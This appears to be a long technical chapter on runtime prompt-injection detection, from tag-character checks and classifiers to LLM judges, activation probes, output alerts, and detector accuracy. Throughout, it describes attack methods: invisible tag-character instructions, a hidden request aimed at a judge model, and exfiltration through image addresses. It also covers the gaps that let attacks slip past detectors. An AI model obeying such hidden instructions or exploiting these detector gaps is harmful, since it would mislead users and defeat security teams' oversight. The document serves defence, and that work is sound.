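A company can use a runtime detector to inspect text before the model receives it, rather than relying on the model alone to resist injected instructions. The fastest checks look at individual characters, and slower ones try to judge what the text means. Suppose the cardboard supplier has now written the advice about renewing the contract in tag characters, and the buyer asks the email assistant for a summary.

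### Reading the characters

A character check examines the stored text, regardless of how it looks on a screen. The program goes through the email one code point at a time, looking for numbers in the tag block. It passes over the news about prices and deliveries and flags every character of the hidden sentence.

Microsoft's first version of the signature for Defender for Office 365 used only this rule. It kept matching a small group of legitimate emails, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, so Microsoft excluded those flags. Such an exemption is safe only if it is limited to complete, valid flags, because an attacker could also put a hidden sentence after a black flag emoji.

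Outside these flags, tag characters are so rare in ordinary mail that Microsoft recommends treating them as a strong sign of something abnormal. The abnormality is not always prompt injection, as the loan offers showed.

Cisco tolerates flag emoji more crudely, with a rule that matches a text only if it contains more than ten tag characters. The rule is written for YARA, a tool that searches files for patterns. England's flag uses six tag characters, so one flag passes but two cause a false alarm. Very short hidden messages also pass, which Cisco accepts because real injected instructions are likely to be longer.

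Once the check has found tag characters, the application can delete them, decode them or reject the whole email. After deletion, the model receives only the news about prices and deliveries. AWS warns that a deletion program often proposed online can fail in Java, which stores each tag character in two halves. Deleting some characters can bring stray halves together to form a new tag character. AWS advises developers to delete stray halves as well and to repeat the process until the text stops changing. Its Python version needs only one pass because Python does not join the halves.

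Deleting the tag characters protects the model, but unless the application keeps a record, nobody learns that the supplier tried to influence the assistant. Decoding preserves the evidence because the program converts each tag character back to its ASCII counterpart and passes the resulting text to later checks or a security team. Defender for Cloud, for example, shows analysts the prompt behind an ASCII smuggling alert (Shiran_H, 2025, *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud*). Decoding would also distinguish the loan offers, whose hidden characters were only spaces, from the fake invoice with its request to forward the message.

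Rejecting the email is safe, but the buyer would miss the news about prices. AWS offers this option through "denied topics" in Bedrock Guardrails, where the developer describes the unwanted content and adds sample phrases. The feature can block a text or report it, but it cannot remove just the unwanted part. AWS tells customers to test it for false positives on the traffic they expect.

Zero-width characters need a more lenient rule because they have many legitimate uses. One possible test, based on the proposal to define "misplaced" characters in Unicode, is to flag an invisible character only where it serves no purpose in an emoji or script. This would be harder to program than checking for a single range of numbers, but Graves's results for GPT-5.2 are a reason to check for more than tag characters.

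The character check has to come before any word search, or the search will miss split words like those in the loan offers. Microsoft's advice is to "normalize before you match".

### Why a rule about meaning is harder

A program can tell from the email alone whether it contains a tag character outside a valid flag. Unicode fixes the range of tag characters and the list of widely supported flags is short, so two correctly written programs will always agree, though the characters they find may be harmless.

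Whether a sentence is an injected instruction also depends on what the user wanted. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, define an injection as a request in a tool's output for the agent to do something other than what its user requested. A detector that receives only the email cannot apply this definition reliably, because the email does not show whether the buyer asked for a summary or told the assistant to follow the email's instructions.

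Ordinary email also contains many instructions. Kale and Vishwanath give the example of a request to bring a laptop to Thursday's workshop, which reads like a command but is meant for a person. A detector can list all 128 code points in the tag block, but it can't list every way to advise someone to renew a contract. Microsoft calls deterministic detection of indirect injection, meaning detection with a guarantee, an open research challenge. Checks on a text's meaning therefore produce estimates, and each kind of check has its own typical mistakes.

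### Phrase rules and similarity to known attacks

A phrase rule searches the text for a list of phrases that often occur in attacks, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions. Someone has to write and update the list, but the search takes very little time. The rule misses paraphrases and languages the list does not cover. It also flags articles about prompt injection, as Google found when it searched the web for such phrases. The supplier's sentence contains no typical attack phrase, even after decoding, so it would probably pass.

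A similarity check can catch some paraphrases of known attacks. The detector converts the whole passage into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of stored examples. If the closest examples are attacks, the detector treats the passage as suspicious. The check can miss an attack unlike any stored example. It can also flag a harmless email that resembles an attack, so the stored examples should include harmless text too.

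Similarity to labelled examples can also help another detector. In one experiment in *Send a SCOUT First* (2026), the system retrieved the five labelled examples most similar to the new text and showed them to a language model, which judged the text. Another version retrieved similar examples that the model had previously misjudged. Both versions took slightly longer than asking the model without examples.

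### Trained classifiers and Prompt Guard

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of following a written list. It takes a text and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the application treats the text as an attack. If the supplier's email scores 0.4 and the threshold is 0.5, the email passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag it, but would also flag every harmless email that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

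Meta's Prompt Guard is a widely used example. The second version came out in April 2025, according to Curiosity's *Prompt Guard 2*. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to migrate to it from the first. It comes in two sizes, 86M and 22M, named for their number of parameters in millions. Both are small language models that Meta trained further to label text "benign" or "malicious", so they cannot write an answer or explain a verdict.

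Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes training examples that included ordinary web text, harmless prompts, known injections and jailbreaks, artificial injections, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. Meta added a penalty for overconfident scores on harmless examples, to stop the model from fitting them too closely. It also changed the tokeniser to resist attacks that insert spaces or break up words. The larger model works in several languages, and Meta tested both sizes in eight, including Hindi and Thai. The smaller model was built on a base without multilingual training and does worse outside English.

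Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions. The first version also had an "injection" label for text that might make a model follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because the aim was "too broad to be useful". This is understandable, since a polite request to send an invoice by Friday could fit that label. But the supplier's sentence contains no request to disregard anything, so it is benign under the narrower definition, and a classifier that passed it would be working as intended.

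*InjecGuard* (2024) showed that some classifiers had learned from their training examples to associate single words, such as "ignore", with attacks. ProtectAI's second classifier and Meta's first Prompt Guard both flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word. Such a classifier might stop a colleague's email asking the buyer to ignore yesterday's order.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two newer models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, raised no false alarms on a set of harmless prompts with such trigger words. IBM's Granite wrongly flagged under 2% of the prompts with one trigger word and over 10% of those with three.

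Formatting can also cause false alarms. Zhuowen Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on the text that simulated agents receive from their tools, which often looks like a database record. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a record containing only a notice that a password had been updated. In a related test, keeping only the values and not the field labels cut PIGuard's false alarms by two thirds and hardly changed its detection rate at the usual threshold.

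Another detector, Sheltron, lets developers label the source of the text. When Liu labelled harmless records as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate on one benchmark fell from 85.6% to 4.4%.

Liu concludes that detectors work best on text in the same form as their training examples. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks in one collection, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool results, PIGuard was no better at catching those 53 than the nine it had never seen. A company protecting an email assistant should therefore look for a classifier trained on whole emails, or fine-tune one on its own mail, as Meta recommends for Prompt Guard.

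### Prompt Shields

Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifies user prompts and documents separately. It is now part of the guardrails in Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. Older descriptions place it in Azure AI Content Safety, which has become Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, according to a notice on Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025). Microsoft keeps training the classifier on new attack techniques, so year-old test results may not describe the current product.

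The check on user prompts looks for direct injection and jailbreaks. Microsoft's documentation lists four classes of attack: attempts to change the system's rules, fake conversations inside a single message, role-play that removes restrictions, and requests that use encodings or ciphers. One of its example attacks is a user asking to talk only in URL encoding, the notation that web addresses use for special characters, though a web developer might make the same request innocently.

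The check on documents covers the same four classes and adds six that suit attacks by an outsider, such as fraud, malware and gathering information. One class, "manipulated content", includes commands that push specific information. This arguably describes the supplier's advice, which is benign under Prompt Guard 2's definition. Two detectors can therefore classify the email differently and both be correct by their own standards.

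Checking user prompts separately from retrieved content gives the detector some evidence of whether an instruction is authorized. A buyer who tells the assistant to recommend a renewal is using it normally, but the same instruction in a supplier's email is suspicious. However, the application has to send each text to the right check, and a user who pastes an email into the chat box mixes the two.

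Developers also choose the points where Prompt Shields runs, which Microsoft calls "intervention points", and what happens after a detection. The user prompt check runs on the user's input, and the document check can run on both the user's input and tool responses. In "annotate" mode, the service notifies the application of a detected attack without filtering the text, while in "block" mode it blocks the text.

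To reduce false positives, Microsoft suggests annotating instead of blocking, looking at which class of attack caused the alarm, or exempting trusted sources from the document check. Exempting regular suppliers is risky. The cardboard supplier may already be on the trusted list, and documents sent by a criminal who takes over a trusted supplier's mailbox would also skip the check.

Prompt Shields includes a feature called Spotlighting, which is meant to prevent injection rather than detect it. It converts documents to Base64 before the model receives them, so that the model can distinguish them from the user's words and treat them as less trustworthy. Spotlighting is still in preview and is off by default. The encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push a large file over the input limit. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its replies, which can confuse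 users.

### A second language model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model with instructions to look for attacks. Unlike most classifiers, it can take the user's request into account. A developer can also change the question it is asked without collecting new training data. Liu gave two models the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the model would begin its answer with "Yes" instead of "No".

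Language models used as judges can be better than small classifiers at detecting indirectly worded attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that classifiers did very poorly on realistic attacks that hid their aim behind a story or a roundabout request, and that several judges did better than specialised safety models.

Which attacks a judge catches depends on the question it is given. Liu asked the models about actions and told them not to flag ordinary requests between people. One of the judges caught most of the attacks involving harmful code but only about 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. The supplier's advice belongs to the second group because it changes the summary without triggering any action. Liu did not try other wordings. A broader question might have caught more attacks, but probably with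 more false alarms.

Detection accuracy can also depend on the number of models used. *CourtGuard* (2025) compared a system of several cooperating agents with a single model. The agents were better at recognising harmless prompts but worse at recognising injections.

A judge also has to read the attacker's text, which can contain instructions for the judge itself. The fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 contained a hidden request to classify the email as harmless, apparently aimed at such a judge.

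### Detectors that read the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations or hidden states, and a detector can check them for signs that the model has just read an injected instruction.

The simplest version is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes on six open models, using simulated tasks from AgentDojo. Each probe used the activations at the last token before the agent's reply, when the agent had read a tool's output but not yet acted on it. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway.

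Other methods look for changes inside the model. Microsoft's TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads outside text to see whether it has drifted from the user's task. Attention Tracker, which Kale and Vishwanath also describe, checks whether parts of the model shift their attention from the original instruction to an injected one.

Probes can pick up the wrong signal, just as classifiers do. In the usual training data, the attack examples come from moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the harmless examples come from earlier or later in the same conversation. The two groups therefore also differ in position and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath tested a simple formula that used only seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model itself. It did almost as well as the probes on the standard test.

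They then compared each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged most of the clean twins and nearly all the look-alikes. In the email assistant, these probes could raise an alarm whenever a supplier put a notice about holiday closing times in a box with an official-looking heading.

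Adding clean twins and look-alikes to the training data removed most of these false alarms. False alarms also stayed low in applications absent from the training data, but there the new probes missed more attacks written as plain text. The same additions helped a simple classifier that used only the words, so the improvement came from the choice of examples and did not require access to activations.

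Such detectors also differ in what they measure. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared five methods on two models. Methods trained to detect injections or attack-related concepts responded most strongly to injections that failed, while methods based on shifts in attention or on confusion between roles responded most strongly to injections that succeeded. The first kind suits a company that wants a record of every attempt, and the second suits one that mainly wants to stop the attempts that would work. Results could depend strongly on the prompt template, so developers should retest the detector after changing the prompt's layout.

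All these methods need access to the model's internals while it runs, as *DriftNet* (2026) points out. The buyer's company therefore could not use them on a closed model reached over the internet, but the company that runs the model could. Anthropic does this in the auto mode of its coding agent, where a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach the agent.

### How long the checks take, and how they work together

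| Check | Time per text | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.02 seconds | 512 tokens on an A100 graphics processor |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.09 seconds | Same |
| SCOUT, which chooses a detector for each request | 0.88 seconds | Average in its own test |
| GPT-4o as judge | 1.46 seconds | Over the internet |
| GPT-4o as judge with five similar examples | About 1.7 seconds | Over the internet |

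The conditions differ, so only the large gaps matter. *Send a SCOUT First* notes that a judge's response time can vary tenfold between providers, and *CourtGuard* reports that a judge running on a local computer can take several seconds. A delay of a second and a half hardly matters for one summary, but an agent that reads 40 emails and web pages one after another would spend a minute waiting for the judge.

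Developers therefore often use a fast check on everything and send only suspicious text to a judge. More false alarms are then acceptable in the fast check, because each leads to a second check instead of losing the user an email. But the second checks still take time. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many would be needed for a million tool outputs, 1% of them attacks, in applications the probes had been trained on. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 outputs to the second check, and their improved probe would send 74,000. At one second each, those checks would take about 88 hours and 21 hours. A stricter threshold would reduce both figures.

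How the application responds to the final verdict matters as much as the speed. In Liu's setup, the application drops a flagged tool result or stops to ask a person, so a false alarm about a password confirmation can ruin a task that involved no attack. Anthropic's probe instead adds a warning for the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. This limits the damage from false alarms but gives less protection against real attacks, because the agent still receives the injected instruction.

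### Where the input checks leave gaps

Even an accurate detector can fail if the text it inspects differs from the text the model receives. For example, an email may reach the detector as HTML but reach the model as plain text, after other software has removed the formatting or changed some characters. AWS warns that such differences can let an instruction through a filter. Normalising the email once and giving the result to both the detector and the model prevents this mismatch.

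For some purposes, a detector needs the message as it appears on screen. Microsoft's email filter can take a picture of a message and extract the visible words with optical character recognition (OCR). This helps against fraud aimed at people, because the filter reads what the recipient would read. It would not be enough to detect prompt injection, because the supplier's hidden sentence does not appear in the picture. A detector that compared the picture with the stored text could find both tag characters and white-on-white writing.

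Some text never reaches a detector. If the buyer's company checks only what he types, it will inspect his harmless request for a summary and miss the email that the assistant fetches with a tool. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice for Prompt Shields is to make sure the intervention points match where attacks occur. Anthropic says it scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context window, the text the model can take into account. A company that builds its own assistant can list everything the model receives, including file names, calendar entries and error messages, and check that each item passes through a detector.

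Images and audio need their own checks. Microsoft warns that they can also carry injections, but according to its documentation, Defender for Cloud's AI threat protection scans only text tokens. If the supplier sent his price list as a photograph with an instruction in small print, a model that can read images might follow the instruction, but a text detector would have nothing to inspect. OCR and speech recognition can turn such material into text for the usual checks. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Anthropic runs additional classifiers on the screenshots. If a classifier detects an injection, the agent asks the user to confirm before it acts.

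Long texts are hard to scan because many classifiers accept only a limited number of tokens. Prompt Guard 2's limit is 512, a few hundred English words, which a long email thread easily exceeds. Several of the detectors in Liu's test cut off text beyond their limit, so they cannot detect an instruction near the end. Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Sheltron uses overlapping segments, which makes it less likely that a boundary will divide an instruction.

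Splitting also makes false alarms more likely, because the detector can wrongly flag any of the segments. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, a harmless document with ten segments has a 9.6% chance of triggering at least one alarm. A developer who tested the detector on short emails would need to test it again on long ones before choosing a threshold.

Quoted attacks are difficult for a different reason, because the detector may receive the right text and still misclassify it. Suppose the buyer's IT department sends round a warning about prompt injection that includes an example. The example uses the same words as a real attack, so a phrase rule or classifier may well flag it. Exempting everything in quotation marks would let attackers avoid detection by adding quotation marks. A company could add harmless quotations to the training data, or use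 a judge that considers the rest of the message and the user's request. Until it has tested one of these, it could annotate such emails instead of blocking them, so that staff still receive the warning.

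## How detectors inspect model responses and tool calls

An input check can miss the supplier's advice about the contract because the advice resembles ordinary business talk or because the email never passes through the check. In the classic version of Foundry, for instance, the check for indirect attacks is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*. A missed injection may still show in what the assistant writes or tries to do, so developers can check both its replies and its tool calls.

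A check on the output can catch an attack without recognising it. For example, if a password appears in a summary of an email about cardboard boxes, something has gone wrong, whether the instruction arrived in tag characters, white text or a photograph that the input detector could not read.

### What a reply can reveal

Microsoft Defender for Cloud monitors applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and alerts a company's security team to suspected attacks. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* describes each alert and gives its severity.

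One alert is triggered when a model's response contains credentials, such as passwords or access keys. An injection is only one possible cause. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025) explains that the model may have learned a password from its training data, or a prompt may have led the application to fetch one from a connected system.

Three other alerts concern links to known phishing sites and differ by where the link came from. The first covers links from the application, its model or its data, which suggests that someone has tampered with one of them. The second covers links sent by a user, who may be trying to plant the link in the application's data, or may be an employee asking whether a suspicious link is safe. The third covers links of unclear origin.

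Defender's alert for ASCII smuggling concerns invisible instructions sent to a model. Developers can also check the model's replies for invisible tag characters, as Rehberger suggested. This should cause few false alarms, because an assistant rarely has a reason to write these characters outside a flag emoji.

A reply can also reveal the system prompt, which may help an attacker plan the next attempt. A developer can search replies for the prompt's exact wording, but this would miss a summary or a translation.

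Another Defender alert flags types of sensitive data that have not appeared in an application's replies before. It should go off if the email assistant suddenly lists ten passport numbers after never mentioning one, but it might well miss a theft of bank details if the assistant shows them every day. Microsoft keeps the alert silent for a time on new applications, which have no history to compare with.

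Foundry's filter for personal information in replies needs no history. It looks for details such as names, addresses and phone numbers, so it could also remove the supplier's phone number from a summary when the buyer wanted it there. The filter is in preview, Microsoft's label for features it has not fully released, and is off by default in the classic version.

### How Microsoft ranks the alerts

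The table covers the alerts for models and the applications built on them.

| What Defender reports | Severity | Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII smuggling | High | No |
| Jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields blocked | Medium | No |
| Jailbreak attempt that Prompt Shields detected but did not block | Medium | No |
| Credentials in a response | Medium | No |
| Known phishing link from the application, its model or its data | High | No |
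| Known phishing link from a user | High | No |
| Known phishing link of unclear origin | High | No |
| Unusual tool use | Low | No |
| Sensitive data of a type new to the application | Medium | Yes |
| Attempts to learn the application's instructions or abilities | Low | Yes |

An alert's severity does not show how far an attack progressed. An ASCII smuggling alert is rated high even if the model could not decode the text, while an alert for unusual tool use, which may mean that an injection has worked, is rated low. This may be because hidden text in tag characters rarely has an innocent explanation, whereas an unusual tool call may only mean that someone has given the application a new task. A team that reads only the high alerts could therefore investigate failed attempts and miss a successful one.

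Microsoft's own pages are inconsistent about the ASCII smuggling alert. anas_hadidi's guide from December 2025 rates its severity as medium. That rating and the alert's attack categories are the same as those of the alert directly above it, so this may be a copying mistake.

Microsoft also published a list of alerts for agents built with Foundry, all marked as preview. Many matched the alerts for models, but the list also included alerts for a malicious link in a tool's response (high severity) and for an attempt to extract an agent's hidden instructions (low severity). Microsoft added support for these agents on 2 February 2026. On 1 July, it replaced their alerts with equivalents in Agent 365, a service for managing agents that needs its own licence, and kept the alerts for models in Defender for Cloud. Miller (2026) confirmed the move in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance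 Agent 365* and noted that it raised customers' costs. Microsoft still labels agent protection as a preview in its overview of the new arrangement.

### Comparing a tool call with the past and with the request

Defender's alert for unusual tool use goes off when an application calls a tool in a way that isn't expected of it. If the buyer's assistant normally only searches the mailbox, an attempt to change a supplier's payment details is easy to spot. But an email confirming the renewal may look normal if the assistant already writes to the cardboard supplier every week.

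Foundry's Task Adherence feature, also in preview, compares the tool call with what the user asked for. The buyer wanted a summary, so an email confirming a renewal does not match the request, even if the assistant has often emailed the supplier before. Microsoft designed the feature to give a reason with each warning. In Microsoft's sample output, the reason is that an agent tried to share a document externally without the user's request or confirmation. According to Microsoft, the developer can then block the call, log it or require approval.

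This comparison is less clear when the request is vague. If the buyer had asked the assistant to "deal with" the supplier's email, confirming the renewal might fit the request.

A detector can also check an agent's actions before they run. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, the agent's software can send each planned step to Defender and wait for permission. According to Microsoft (2026), the message includes the planned action and its inputs, the results of earlier steps, and information about the user. Defender then allows or blocks the step.

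Microsoft gives the example of a finance agent that processes every message sent to an invoice mailbox. An outsider emails what appears to be an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's documents for sensitive information and send it to him. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never sees the information. In a second example, an employee edits a shared document to make an agent read a confidential file and email its contents to an outside address. The agent reads the file, but Defender blocks the email, so the contents do not leave the company. Microsoft wrote both scenarios to explain the product, so they do not show how often Defender makes the right decision.

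### What blocking, marking and alerting can prevent

Blocking stops a reply or a tool call before it takes effect. It is the only one of the three responses that can prevent the harm by itself, but a false alarm can block a legitimate answer or interrupt a task.

Marking, which Microsoft calls "annotate" mode, lets the text through with a warning that the application can use to hide a link, show a notice or ask the user what to do. Marking prevents nothing unless the developer has written code to act on the warning. Foundry offers this option for models, but agents can use only the setting that both annotates and blocks.

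An alert goes to the security team, often after the reply has reached the user. It cannot recall an email or undo a payment, but a team that acts quickly can limit the damage, for example by changing a leaked password before anyone uses it. If the leak is a one-time login code, the team may have less than a minute. The alert also helps the team find out what happened, and Microsoft lets customers choose whether it includes the suspicious text. With an ASCII smuggling alert, the team would still have to work out whether a user attacked the application, pasted hidden text without knowing it, or asked about a document that contained it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in its catalogue of defences, classes Defender's AI alerts as a way to detect attacks and rates their coverage of malicious links and leaked credentials as partial.

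The two jailbreak alerts have the same severity, but one is for attempts that Prompt Shields blocked and the other is for attempts that got through, either because of the customer's settings or because detection confidence was too low. The second alert deserves attention first, since the model may have done what the attacker wanted.

Blocking and alerting can also fail separately. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if a company has not connected its Microsoft 365 data, Defender still blocks suspicious steps in Copilot Studio but the alerts do not appear in the security portal, so the security team could miss an attacker's repeated attempts. The opposite happened in Agent 365, where customers' blocking rules stopped blocking on 1 July 2026 until the customers redefined them, as Microsoft had warned in its migration instructions.

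Microsoft Defender also protects coding agents such as Claude Code on a user's own computer. This protection, still in preview, inspects prompts, planned tool calls and tool responses. In audit mode, Defender records a suspected injection and raises an alert but lets the action continue, and in block mode it stops the action. Microsoft advises companies to begin in audit mode and check the accuracy of the detections before switching to block mode, although Defender does not stop real attacks during that trial.

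A company also has to check which tool calls the detector receives. A Foundry agent with its own guardrail inherits nothing from its model's guardrail. If the developer leaves tool calls out of the agent's settings, nothing scans them, even if the model's settings are strict. According to Trent, the protection in Agent 365 covers only tools that the agent reaches through certain connections or that the company has registered, so an agent with unsupported tools can act outside that protection.

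### Replies that arrive in pieces

Most chat applications stream replies, displaying them while the model is still writing. A detector then has to judge unfinished text, or the user has to wait for the full reply.

By default, Bedrock Guardrails holds back each piece of the reply until the scan finishes. This causes a short delay, but the user sees only text that has passed. In the faster, asynchronous mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. If the scan finds a problem, Guardrails blocks the rest of the reply, but the user may already have read the problematic text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that this mode cannot mask sensitive information.

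Microsoft offers the same choice. According to its *Content streaming*, the warning in asynchronous mode arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, and the application has to remove what it has already displayed. A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, which is longer than many email summaries. A six-digit login code would be on the screen before the warning arrived. If the reply contained an image whose address carried stolen data, as in EchoLeak, the browser could send the data out by requesting the image at once, and removing the image afterward would not undo the leak.

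Even if the application holds back text until it has been checked, the detector may have too little text to judge. By default, a streamed reply from a Bedrock agent is checked every 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A web address is often longer than that, so a detector that looked at each piece alone might receive the harmless start of an address in one piece and meaningless letters in the next. Larger pieces give the detector more context but make the user wait longer. The choice is easier for a tool call, because the application can wait for the complete call before running it.

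A filter can also be unavailable. If Azure OpenAI's filter is down or too slow, the user receives the reply unfiltered. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to look for the error message that accompanies such replies. An application that handles confidential data could withhold them, but it would then fail whenever the filter does.

### Harm that looks ordinary

The checks so far look for something out of place, such as a password, a phishing link or an unexpected tool call. The supplier's original aim requires none of these, because the summary only has to recommend renewing the contract.

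Microsoft describes a similar case in which a finance analyst clicks a link to a news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The link's address contains an instruction to make the summary negative, and the tool includes the whole address in its prompt. The tool sends no data and runs no code, but the analyst gets a slanted summary that looks trustworthy. Microsoft recommends removing such hidden parts from the input and keeping logs of prompts and documents, so that investigators can trace an odd summary to its source once someone notices it.

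Foundry has a preview feature that flags statements in a reply that the source documents do not support. If the check receives the email with its hidden text, it may treat the advice to renew as well supported, because the supplier's sentence is in the source document. The check would be more likely to flag the advice if the application deleted the tag characters from its copy of the email first.

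Harmful actions can look ordinary too. Microsoft points out that a manipulated agent may stay within its permissions, which makes the attack hard to detect with traditional controls. The invoice fraud that Sublime Security found involved only a request to forward an email to the accounts department, something a financial controller's assistant might do every day.

Defender's link alerts have a related weakness because they depend on Microsoft already knowing that an address is malicious. An attacker's new website has no bad reputation yet, and a link to a reputable service can still carry data if that service passes it on. anas_hadidi recommends checking every link against reputation data before the user receives it, but this helps only with known sites. An application can avoid the problem by removing all outside links from its replies, as Microsoft appears to have done in Copilot after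 Rehberger's report. The buyer would then lose useful links, such as one to the supplier's delivery schedule.

For tool calls, anas_hadidi suggests separating the model's decision from its execution. The model can only request an action, and another program checks the request against the company's rules before carrying it out. That program could refuse any email to an unfamiliar address, whatever the model had read. It would still allow the confirmation to the cardboard supplier, a regular contact, unless the company also had a rule about contracts.

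### Asking the user first

When no rule can determine whether an action is right, the application can ask the user. Microsoft recommends this for Foundry agents that are at risk of indirect injection and use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software. Microsoft rates the recommendation as high severity, though it is still in preview.

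Approval works well when the action itself looks wrong. The buyer asked for a summary, so the question "Send an email confirming the contract renewal?" will surprise him, and he can say no even if he hasn't seen the supplier's hidden sentence.

User approval works less well when the action looks reasonable and only its origin is suspicious. A financial controller whose assistant proposes forwarding an invoice to the accounts department may see nothing wrong. She might refuse if she knew that the sender had written the request in invisible characters, but the approval screen shows only the proposed email. The screen would be more useful if it also showed the source of the request and any hidden text from that source in readable form.

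Approval offers almost no protection when the hidden text is in the action itself, a weakness Rehberger had pointed out. If an injected instruction has added a rival's prices in invisible tag characters to a short thank-you note, the buyer may read the note carefully, approve it and send the supplier the prices. The application has to delete or decode these characters before it shows him the note, and then send exactly the text he approved.

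## Measured accuracy of detectors

To measure a detector's accuracy, a tester runs it on texts already labeled as attacks or harmless. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. If a detector flags 180 of 200 emails with injected instructions and 20 of 1,000 ordinary supplier emails, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%.

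A detector's detection rate and false positive rate both depend on its threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting. Many researchers therefore fix the false positive rate, often at 1%, and compare detection rates there. *PVDetector* (2026), for example, set each threshold so that at most one of 100 harmless queries raised an alarm, and then measured accuracy on other queries. Because 100 queries is a small sample, there is about a one-in-five chance that the true false positive rate at a threshold chosen this way is above 3%.

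### When attacks are rare

Suppose a company's email assistant reads a million messages, 100 of which contain an attack. Its detector has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 99 of the attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about 1% of the messages it flags contain an attack.

In general, if a share π of the messages are attacks, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the share of alarms that are real is πd / (πd + (1 − π)f). When attacks are rare, f matters far more than d. In the example, a perfect detection rate would catch one more attack and leave all the false alarms. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so about half of the alarms would be real. Half of the original detector's alarms would also be real if 1% of the messages were attacks.

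Perplexity's *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's classifier flagged about 603,000 pages that its browser agent read in real use between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers added pages containing typical attack phrases, removed duplicates and had three language models vote on the remaining 1.09 million pages. Only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, got the four votes out of six needed to count as containing an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would have been false. The four-vote threshold may have been too strict, but the result is in line with the calculation.

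### LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) compared three open-source detection packages. Gakh and Bahsi both work at universities and did not make the packages. They tested prompt leaking, a direct injection in which the user gets the model to reveal its system prompt. They built an application for chatting about documents, wrote attacks of eleven kinds, and kept 1,000 of each kind that reliably worked on the application. They also used 1,000 ordinary prompts.

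| Package | What raises an alarm | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | One classifier | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff, with repairs | Any one of four checks | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | A classifier and a similarity check together, or one of two other checks | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| The researchers' own combination | Selected checks from Vigil and Rebuff | 98.1% | 1.6% |

LLM Guard caught nearly every attack, but its false positive rate would mean about 127,000 false alarms in the million-message example. Vigil raised no false alarms, but the test included only 1,000 harmless prompts, so its true rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms in the same example.

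This collection had eleven attacks for every harmless prompt, which makes the popular F1 score misleading. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real, on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.956 here, higher than Vigil's 0.912. Gakh and Bahsi therefore also used a version of F1 that gives much more weight to avoiding false alarms, and Vigil scored higher on it than the other two packages.

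LLM Guard and Vigil both use the second version of ProtectAI's classifier, so the test also shows how much the threshold affects accuracy. LLM Guard fixes the threshold at 0.92. In Vigil, a threshold of 0.98 cut the classifier's false positive rate to 5.0% and still caught 98.6% of attacks. At 0.999, the false positive rate was 1.4% and the detection rate was 96.8%.

Rebuff's result depends on repairs that its users would have to make themselves. One repair is to the check for the canary word, a random string that the package adds to the system prompt. If the string appears in a reply, the prompt has leaked. As supplied, this check caught at most 1% of any kind of attack in Rebuff and none in Vigil. When the researchers added a line telling the model when to reveal the string, Rebuff's check caught between 41% and 94%, depending on the kind of attack. They also chose several thresholds using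 the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so new users would probably see somewhat lower accuracy.

Accuracy also depended on the choice of model. Rebuff asks a language model to judge each prompt, and this check flagged half of the harmless prompts with GPT-3.5 but 2.1% with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version detected 86.8% of attacks.

### Harmless texts that resemble attacks

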